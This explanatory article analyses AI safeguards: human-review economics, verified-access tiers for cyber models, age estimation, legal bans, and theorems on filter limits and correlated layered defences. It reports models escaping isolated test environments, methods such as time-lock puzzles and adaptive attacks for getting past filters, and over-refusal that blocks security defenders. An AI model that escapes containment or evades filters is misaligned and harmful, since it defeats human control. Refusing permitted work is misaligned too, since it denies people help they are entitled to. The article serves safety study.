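The European Union's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

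Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

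These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys, they agreed on August 2, 2028.

The article sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. A bank could appoint a qualified person with full authority to reject credit decisions and then give that person 400 of them to review each day. Regulators could check whether such oversight is "effective" with a test like Anthropic's, by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewer stops.

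### When approval is worth the reviewer's time

A small extension of the blocking rule shows how much the number of cases and the quality of the evidence matter. Let R be the cost of one review and c the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer stops, with p (the probability of harm) and H (its size) as before. If the reviewer never refuses a harmless output, the review is worthwhile when

p × c × H > R, or H > R / (p × c).

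If 1 command in 10,000 is harmful and reviewers stop 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, the harm has to be over 73,000 times the cost of a review for review to be worthwhile. If an earlier check instead selects cases of which 1 in 10 is harmful, and reviewers given readable evidence stop 60% of the harmful ones, the harm has to be only about 17 times the cost. The real difference is larger, because each unnecessary request makes reviewers less likely to stop the next harmful command.

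Approval is therefore most effective for a few high-stakes decisions whose evidence the reviewer can check. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review any high-stakes changes Claude makes to the systems that run a live service. In the diabetes clinic, the agent could send appointment reminders freely, and ordinary code could block any pump setting above the fixed maximum. The nurse would see only dose changes, each with the current setting, the new one and the time of the last injection, taken from the pump's log rather than the agent's summary.

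## Limiting who may use a system and for what

If someone asks a model for a program that exploits a flaw in a web server, a reviewer can work out what the program does and still not know whether the person has permission to attack that server. A security team might need the program to test a repair, while a criminal could use it to break in. OpenAI's rules for its cybersecurity customers treat dual-use work as abuse if the user means harm, lacks permission or goes beyond the permission they have. The request may include none of these facts, and a criminal can lie about all of them.

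The security team needs a program that works, so a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details isn't enough. The developer can instead find out who is asking and answer verified users more freely.

In the blocking rule, verification changes p, the probability of harm. Suppose 1 in 100 people who ask for such programs is an attacker, and giving an attacker one program is as bad as 1,000 needless refusals. The model should refuse when p is above about 0.1%. Without verification p is 1%, so the model should refuse everyone. Suppose 10,000 of these people then apply for verified access, and the check approves 90% of the honest applicants and 2% of the attackers. That lets in 8,910 honest people and 2 attackers. Among approved users p is about 0.02%, so the model should answer them.

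That result depends on the security of the accounts as much as on the vetting. If criminals took over just 1 in 500 approved accounts, p would rise to about 0.2% and the model should refuse again. The same vetting would be too weak for weapons, where the threshold is about 0.01%, so the model should refuse even approved users.

### From default limits to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the whole process for Claude. Everyone starts with the default limits. Customers can have Claude review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts without joining the program. Claude's safeguards may block customers outside the program from confirming that a flaw is exploitable or running a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system.

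To get further, a customer has to prove who they are. Individuals show a physical passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A firm that wants to do offensive work also needs evidence that Anthropic can check independently, such as a recognised testing accreditation; a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A smaller firm without an accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show a recent piece of client work.

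Approved customers then get wider permissions in one of three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Attack tests on power grids or flight systems |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
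| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Approval at any level covers only the customer's own systems at first, so a firm that tests its clients' systems needs separate permission. Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference. The program does not change Claude's other safeguards, so a verified penetration tester who asks about pathogens faces the same limits as anyone else.

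By default, Anthropic keeps the data of the program's members so that it can look for misuse and have people review automated flags. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service can't join yet because Bedrock doesn't support that review. Organisations with an exemption can use the program without data retention.

Finally, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation in the upper tiers adds more users than its tier permits, all its workspaces automatically lose the wider permissions until it removes some.

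The account rules address the problem of stolen accounts. Members must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 even the lowest tier requires a login method that resists phishing. Red Team Access also requires background checks and company-controlled devices. But organisations themselves attest that they follow many of these measures, so a careless member could weaken the system without Anthropic noticing.

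### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's Daybreak program has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced research and authorised attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many requests different models completed in a test of advanced techniques, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
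|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue access switches off the filters around the model, but this made almost no difference in this test because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to refuse. OpenAI had to train a separate model that would answer. The test contained the kind of request that Red exists for, not everyday work such as analysing malware, so the 2.0% doesn't show that Blue is useless. The test also counts all responses, whether or not they are correct.

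OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the default limits, and Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so its tiers can reduce a user's permissions as well as extend them.

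OpenAI at first limited the use of Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Blue. But according to OpenAI's help page, Blue members still get Astra with its standard safeguards unless their organisation also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a still more specialised model in November 2026, which even Red members need separate approval to use. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside firm, Persona, verifies a company's business, and OpenAI then checks whether the company is suitable. After approval, the wider permissions stay off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects. Red members must use single sign-on, which puts all logins under the company's control. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts programmatic requests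 only from network addresses on an approved list.

These precautions reflect how useful the model could be to both attackers and defenders. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI said it had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 in the core of Linux. The owners have patched them all. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the systems its user names, because an honest customer's agent can still attack the wrong target. It added monitoring to detect when the model breaks this rule, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI during high-risk work.

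Monitoring also has drawbacks for customers. In late October, OpenAI told Blue members that it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share data. Members objected that their work would train models that compete with them. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, told Johnson that they could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. The members' concern is understandable, since a record of a defender's work may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

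Trust-based access is also used in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists it among the safeguards for a life-sciences model. Vetting has to be stricter in biology because the harm is harder to undo.

### The defenders' objection

Security teams complain that the default limits hurt them more than they hurt attackers. Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's security research group Talos, argues this in *The safety penalty*. When a model refuses to explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to do the work by hand while the attack continues. Attackers avoid the delay by running open-weight models that refuse less, and Bianco reports that state-backed groups did so after AI companies banned them.

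The main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model, being tested without its usual guardrails, broke out of its closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with its main hosted model, but the model refused. The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed its response. Hugging Face had the expertise to switch quickly, but most organisations don't.

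Safeguards can also block harmless work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points in a programmer's work. The safeguards blocked the question and referred Helton to the verification program.

The developers accept much of the complaint. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately wants, and it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because researchers kept running into refusals. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues for keeping the tiers because there is a "defender's window", a limited time to give defenders advanced AI before similar offensive abilities become widely available. It is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

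Verification helps only those who arrange it in advance. Even a two-day decision is very slow during a break-in, and Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are currently taking longer than the two-week target. Bianco recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback model ready, which they can do while also applying for verified access.

Whether the default limits do more good than harm depends largely on how far hosted models are ahead of those that attackers can download. In the earlier example, giving an attacker one exploit program was as bad as 1,000 needless refusals. If a downloadable model would let the attacker do 95% of the same damage, a refusal prevents only the remaining 5%, which is as bad as 50 needless refusals. The share of attackers above which the model should refuse then rises from about 0.1% to about 2% of the people asking. If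 1 in 100 is an attacker, the model should answer everyone.

Bianco argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Bianco made this argument a week before OpenAI announced Astra's rating, so the gap in cybersecurity may have widened since then. The argument for strict limits is strongest for the newest models and weakens as open-weight models catch up. OpenAI's tiers partly follow this pattern, since Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Sol.

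### Estimating a user's age

Age raises a similar problem, because a romantic role-play that is acceptable for an adult can harm a 13-year-old who types the same words. Asking for a date of birth is simple, but children can enter a false one. Some providers therefore estimate a person's age from how they use their account or from a photograph of their face.

NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that OpenAI applies ChatGPT's youth safety protections to anyone it suspects of being under 18, whatever birthdate they gave.

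Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 100,000 of them under 18. Its estimator recognises 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It then protects 90,000 minors, misses 10,000 and restricts 45,000 adults, so a third of the people in the teenage version are adults. A stricter cut-off might miss only 3,000 minors but restrict 135,000 adults. (These figures are made up.)

Errors are most common among people close to the age limit, who differ little from those just across it but fall under different laws and provider rules. When the US standards agency NIST tested software that estimates age from faces in 2024, even the most accurate program was off by about three years on average. Such a tool can separate most 10-year-olds from 30-year-olds, but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

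An adult whom the estimator mistakes for a minor usually has to give up some privacy to correct the error, by supplying a selfie or an identity document. The service or its contractor then holds sensitive data that it didn't need before. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. Estimating age from behaviour avoids collecting documents from everyone, but the service has to analyse how all its users behave, including those who never needed protection.

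Mistakenly restricting someone matters less if the restricted version is still useful. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026, remains a general chatbot. It suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours and lets families set hours when it is unavailable. It also warns teenagers who try to upload private images and has stronger protections against expressing personal feelings towards them. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI would also notify parents with linked accounts when a teenager breaks its rules on violence.

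Other providers have barred minors from particular products. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. Adults whom these companies mistake for minors lose the whole product until they prove their age, so each false positive does more harm.

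A provider can also apply the same limit to users of all ages. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some limits apply at any age, while under-18s will get even less practical information about weapons than adults. A universal limit requires no age estimate, so it suits material that few adults would miss. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which may give some evidence of how well the measures work.

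### Warnings and suspensions

A filter that blocks an answer leaves the user free to try again. In November 2026 OpenAI added a response to users who try to obtain sexual material about children. ChatGPT shows them a warning that explains the consequences and points to specialist help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours, but keeps that help available. According to Newsroom America, if users repeat the violation, OpenAI may restrict them for longer, close their account or report them to the authorities.

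Pausing a user's access after a blocked attempt makes repeated attempts much slower. In the earlier example, a user had a 64% chance of getting past a filter within 20 attempts. If each blocked attempt leads to a one-day pause, 20 attempts take nearly three weeks, and the longer restrictions would probably begin before then. The user could open new accounts, though, unless the provider can recognise the same person.

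Some evidence suggests that warnings change behaviour. Researchers at the University of Tasmania evaluated a similar message on Pornhub's British site and reported in 2024 that searches for abuse material fell. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity that helped create that message, also advised OpenAI. People may respond differently to a chatbot, and OpenAI's version is too new for a proper evaluation.

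A wrong suspension does more harm than a wrong refusal because the user loses access to the whole service for a day. A survivor describing childhood abuse, or a social worker drafting a case note, might lose the conversation at a very bad time. A service should therefore require stronger evidence to suspend a user than to block one answer.

### Laws that forbid a use

Providers can change their own limits but not those set by law. Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2, 2025. Companies may not use AI to exploit people's age, disability or poverty in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. They may not build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, or use a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide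 turnover, whichever is higher.

Several of these bans depend on the setting. An employer or a school may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, but the article doesn't ban the same software in a laboratory study of actors. No filter that reads only the output could enforce this rule, because the label "angry" is the same in both settings. The ban's effect is hard to measure because a company that quietly drops a planned feature leaves no public record of it.

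Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Under the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for tasks such as keeping notes. AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions, and a professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

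Associated Press reporters found in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with such bans, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for clearer rules. This shows that the law has affected which apps are available, but it doesn't show any effect on people's health. People can still discuss depression with a general chatbot that doesn't present itself as a therapist, and some may move from a specialised app to one with less clinical supervision.

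A ban also removes tools that might work. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College, people with depression who used a purpose-built chatbot, Therabot, improved more than people on a waiting list. But the researchers monitored the conversations for safety, so the result doesn't justify every app on the market. The harm of a ban depends on whether the people affected could see a human therapist instead.

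California regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs, but does not ban them. Since January 1, 2026, Senate Bill 243 has allowed companies to offer these chatbots only if they have a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring people at risk to a crisis service. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if users could reasonably think otherwise. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and the company must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

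The word "knows" leaves a gap, because a company that never estimates its users' ages can claim to know of very few minors. Evidence on the crisis procedures will also take time, because companies don't have to start reporting the number of crisis referrals to the state until July 1, 2027. A high number could mean that a chatbot recognises distress well or that its users are unusually distressed, so the counts alone won't show whether the law has prevented any deaths.

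### After the weights are public

Age checks, suspensions and access tiers work only while the provider runs the model. A developer can vet people before they download an open-weight model, but it can't control where the copies go. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly within about a week. Whoever runs a copy can give anyone access, keep no logs and ignore a suspension. Vetting the first recipients therefore gives little security unless the developer built protection into the weights, for instance by filtering the training data.

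Legal bans apply regardless of who holds the weights. An employer who uses a downloaded model to read workers' emotions still breaks Article 5, and Illinois can fine a company whose therapy app runs on its own computers. But inspectors can enforce a ban only if they know the system exists. They can find employers and app companies fairly easily, but someone running a model privately at home is harder to find.

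## What filters cannot guarantee and what layers add

Better training data and designs have made filters more accurate, but every filter described so far still makes errors. Enough engineering could eliminate these errors for some rules, but for others this is provably impossible. Developers reduce the remaining risk by stacking several guardrails, which helps to the extent that the guardrails fail on different cases.

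### A perfect filter needs a decidable rule

Amer and colleagues consider a filter that reads an output and either blocks it or passes it. They call the filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. It is easy to meet either condition alone, by blocking everything or passing everything, but hard to meet both at once.

Their theorem concerns a model that can produce any finite text. Such a model has an exact filter if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that for any text, some fixed program always finishes and correctly determines whether the policy forbids it.

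If such a program exists, it can serve as the filter. For the other direction, suppose that someone has an exact filter, which may look at the prompt as well as the output. Then anyone can use it to find out whether the policy forbids a given text:

1. Go through the possible prompts and the model's possible random choices, one combination after another, until one produces the text. The search always ends, because the model can produce any text.
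2. Give that prompt and that text to the filter.
3. Read the verdict, which must be right because the filter is exact.

These three steps are a program that decides the policy. If no program can decide the policy, no filter for it can be exact, even if the filter is a very capable language model.

Whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list is decidable, because a program can read the text once and compare it with the list. A company that bars its chatbot from printing any of 500 product names can therefore enforce that rule perfectly. The guarantee covers only the rule as written, so a misspelled name still gets through.

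### Code that does harm when run

Suppose the rule is instead that a model must never output code that deletes a user's files when run. Imagine a program, the checker, that could decide this for any piece of code. Now take any program P and write a new one with two steps:

1. Simulate P without letting it touch any files.
2. When P finishes, delete the user's files.

The new program does harm only if P finishes, so the checker's result would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that obtains the prediction about itself and then does the opposite, running forever if predicted to finish and stopping if predicted to run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way. The checker therefore can't exist, and neither can an exact filter for this rule.

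A filter can still run the code in isolation and monitor its behavior. That catches programs that do harm early, but a program that has done no harm after an hour may be harmless or may do harm later. A narrower rule that covers only the code's first million steps is decidable, because the filter can run those steps and check the result.

Amer and colleagues similarly prove that no program can separate all true statements about whole numbers from all false ones if the statements may use both addition and multiplication. A program can do this if the statements use only addition. Their proof about text that leads its reader to do harm assumes an idealised reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they point out that it isn't a theorem about persuasion.

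If a policy is undecidable, every filter for it misjudges infinitely many texts. If a filter misjudged only finitely many texts, say a thousand, a developer could add a table with the right verdicts for those texts, and the filter and the table together would decide the policy. A filter that never passes a forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

### Stopping actions as they happen

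A second theorem shows that an exact monitor can exist for the same harm that no filter can screen perfectly by reading a program's code. The monitor watches the program while it runs and can stop it before each action. If the rule names the harmful actions, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, the monitor only has to compare the next action with a list, without predicting anything. This supports checking an agent's tool calls as it makes them instead of judging its plans in advance.

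The guarantee holds only if the monitor observes every action and can stop each one. These conditions often fail in practice. Toyoda and colleagues studied a gateway for all of an agent's tools and found that it checked every action on only 3 of the 15 paths by which the agent could act.

The guarantee also does not hold when the harm is in the content, such as the text of an email. The monitor then has to judge the text before it goes out, so it has the same limit as a filter.

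### What the theorem leaves open

Real models stop at some maximum length, so they have finitely many possible outputs. A table with the right verdict for each one would be a perfect filter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, the table would need 10^5000 entries, far too many to build. But the theorem doesn't rule out a much smaller perfect filter for a particular system.

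The theorem also gives no minimum for the average error. The infinitely many texts that a filter misjudges may be ones that no model will ever write. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that never passes a forbidden output and wrongly blocks as few permitted ones as desired, say one in a million. Some finite list of texts covers all but a millionth of what the model writes, and the filter passes the permitted texts on that list and blocks everything else. Building it would require knowing the right verdict for each text on the list, but because such a filter exists, a hospital can't use the theorem to work out whether its own filter will be wrong 5% of the time or 0.0005%. An attacker who looks for the misjudged texts can do much more harm than the average error suggests.

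### When a correct filter would be too slow

A perfect filter may also exist but take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the observation that a filter should need much less computation than the model it guards, because with equal resources a developer might as well train a trustworthy model instead.

Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that locks a message quickly but requires a long calculation to open it. A harmful request is hidden inside such a puzzle, which is disguised as ordinary text. A model with enough computing time can open the puzzle and act on the request. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, a filter with much less time can't tell the text from a harmless prompt, so only a filter with time to do the whole calculation could get every verdict right.

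Checking answers instead of prompts doesn't always solve the problem. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting in which a filter can't separate harmful answers from harmless ones even with more computing time than the model had.

The main proof uses a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them, which no sensible developer would want. Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. The precedent is a reason for caution, but it provides no estimate of how often existing models would behave this way.

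The difference in computing power is realistic, however. Anthropic's weapons classifiers use roughly 1% of the computation of the model they guard, so the model can do far more with a prompt than the filter can. The proof covers filters without access to the model's internals. A probe has some of that access, so the proof doesn't rule out a probe that detects a request once the model has unpacked it, though it doesn't guarantee that one will.

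### The arithmetic of two filters

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and either can block an output by itself. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of what the first one missed, so 1% of harmful outputs get past both. If they fail on exactly the same cases, the second filter catches nothing that the first one missed, and 10% still get through.

Most pairs are somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the filters' misses, then

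share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two miss rates of 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the two filters together miss 5.5%.

False positives add up across the two filters, because a harmless output has to pass both. The table is based on the assumptions that each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless outputs and that false positives are as correlated as misses.

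| Correlation | Harmful outputs that pass both | Harmless outputs that at least one blocks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.99% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.50% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% |

The value of the second filter again depends on the base rate and the stakes. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful and the first filter misses 10 of them, an independent second filter catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly blocks about 9,900 more harmless exchanges. By the blocking rule, it is worth adding if one harmful answer is worse than about 1,100 needless refusals. If the two filters' misses have a correlation of 0.5 but their false positives are independent, the second filter catches only 4.5 on average, and the threshold doubles to about 2,200. Help with weapons is probably harmful enough to justify the second filter in both cases, but a coarse joke isn't harmful enough in either.

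Very accurate filters are more sensitive to correlation. Two independent filters that each miss 0.1% of harmful outputs would together miss one in a million. A correlation of just 0.01 raises that to about 11 in a million. A developer who multiplies the two miss rates could underestimate the combined rate by a factor of about 11, and the correlation responsible would be too small to notice in most tests.

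In a cascade, by contrast, the system blocks an output only if both stages flag it, so false positives become rare and misses accumulate. With the same two independent filters, a cascade would block only 0.01% of harmless outputs but let through 19% of harmful ones.

### How often safeguards fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for filters that check an agent's actions, using 560 actions that a filter should block. One filter was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

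| Pair | Each misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Adding the second judge halved the misses, but the pair still missed almost five times as many actions as multiplying their miss rates predicts. By the formula above, the correlation between the two judges was about 0.43. The rules missed more actions than either judge did, but pairing a judge with the rules worked better than pairing it with the other judge, because the rules failed on different actions.

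A filter's own accuracy was therefore a poor guide to what it added. Yang extended the rules to cover more cloud services, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (this time counting a referral to a person as a miss), but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A company choosing a second filter would learn more by testing it on the first filter's misses than by comparing published scores.

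The size of the rules' advantage over a fourth judge depended on how Yang counted referrals. Yang added either the rules or a fourth judge to each of the four possible groups of three judges and totaled the newly caught cases. When referrals counted as misses, the rules added 86 catches and a fourth judge added 22. When referrals counted as catches, the totals were 31 and 21. A referral prevents harm only if the person who receives it decides correctly, and the study had no data on those decisions.

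Some actions are hard for every filter to recognise. This shared difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the correlation between judges, depending on the method. The rules also did much worse on actions outside the areas they were written for, where they missed 52.9% and their failures overlapped more with the judges'. Nobody in the test was trying to get past the filters, but someone who knows the rules can look for an action that matches none of them.

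Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against attacks that adapted to each one. On their main model, Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, most of the protection came from a guard model, which cut the attackers' success rate from 74% to 3%. One other safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the remaining five made no clear difference. A different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time.

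The safeguards also tended to fail on the same requests, but the reason is unclear. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards, the two runs succeeded on similar requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No two safeguards had failures that were clearly more correlated than that. The overlap may exist mostly because some requests are easier to get answered, whatever the defence.

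Testing the layers separately underestimated how often the full stack would refuse harmless prompts. From the individual results, Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated that it would refuse 60% of them, but it refused 83%. Both figures are so high partly because the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. The safeguards with adjustable thresholds had each blocked only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. The models in this study are old and small, so the percentages probably don't carry over to current products, but those products still need to be tested with all their layers in place.

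A layer can also be nearly independent of another and still add little. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code, the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's was only about 0.09, but the testers caught too few commands to add much.

### OpenAI's layers after July 2026

Isolation, the main barrier around OpenAI's models, was not enough to keep them from getting into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold.

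OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), isolation, safeguards that block requests or actions, and monitoring. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains which layers OpenAI mainly relies on at each stage of a model's life.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main layers |
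|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' everyday work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Many outside users | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its most capable models without an internet connection. Employees who later use a model for real work need it to reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Isolation then offers little protection, so the other layers have to provide more. After release, OpenAI also looks for misuse across several accounts, which can reveal patterns that are not visible in any single conversation.

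Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with probes on every token and passes suspicious activity to increasingly thorough automated investigators. The cascade uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

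*OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in September, monitors detected a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Isolation had failed again, but this time another layer detected the failure. 日本時事新聞 reports that detection took less than 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later. The work stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent blocks.

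OpenAI also has a central system, Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, and if Control Room fails, the most capable research models stop. However, this speed makes little difference if people take two hours to decide whether to give the instruction.

It makes sense to combine isolation and monitoring because isolation limits what a model can reach, while monitoring looks for signs of trouble in what it does. They can still fail together if both depend on the same software or settings, as when a single setting disabled both the blocking and the record-keeping of Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

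These are mostly OpenAI's descriptions of its own safeguards. EconoTimes notes that the company did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. It also reports that California is suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped testing environments, and wants a court to order safeguards.

### The harm of blocking more

Withholding an output can do harm, so a developer who blocks anything doubtful because no filter is perfect may still cause harm. Amer and colleagues connect this problem to their theorem. Suppose a guarantee of safety must also cover harm from withheld outputs, and nobody knows in advance which permitted output will turn out to be indispensable. The filter must then pass every permitted output and block every forbidden one, which is impossible for an undecidable policy if the model can produce any text.

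That guarantee is very demanding, and Amer and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker one may be enough. The theorem counts texts without measuring their value, but a patient needs one clear warning about a drug, not every possible wording of it, so a filter can block many permitted texts without causing harm.

Their more practical concern is that a filter can hide its faults. If it blocks the messages that would reveal a mistake in its rules, a lack of criticism in the remaining messages is little evidence that the rules are sound. A service can guard against this by having people regularly review a sample of blocked messages and by giving users a way to object that bypasses the filter.

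### Stating a tolerated error rate

When a prohibited output is defined by its meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend rules that specify which errors are acceptable and how often, for what kind of use, against what sort of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. They recommend against rules of the form "the system must never output X" in these cases.

In a made-up example, a hospital could require that no more than 1 in 1,000 of its chatbot's answers to questions from adult wards give a dangerous dose, and that the chatbot wrongly withhold no more than 2% of safe answers. It could also require that testers with no inside knowledge fail to find a reliable way around the check in 40 hours, and that a pharmacist review every reported error within a day. An auditor can measure whether these limits are met, which isn't possible with a rule of "never", and the hospital has to admit how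 much harm it is prepared to risk.

A tolerated rate is useful only if someone can check it. If the true rate of dangerous answers were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none in 3,000 independent tests would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So 3,000 tests without a dangerous answer are fairly good evidence that the hospital meets its limit, at least for questions like those in the test. Checking a limit of one in a million this way would take about 3 million tests, each with a reliable verdict. A developer who wants a rate that low for help with weapons can't establish it with a few thousand test questions, or by multiplying the miss rates of several layers without evidence that the layers fail independently.
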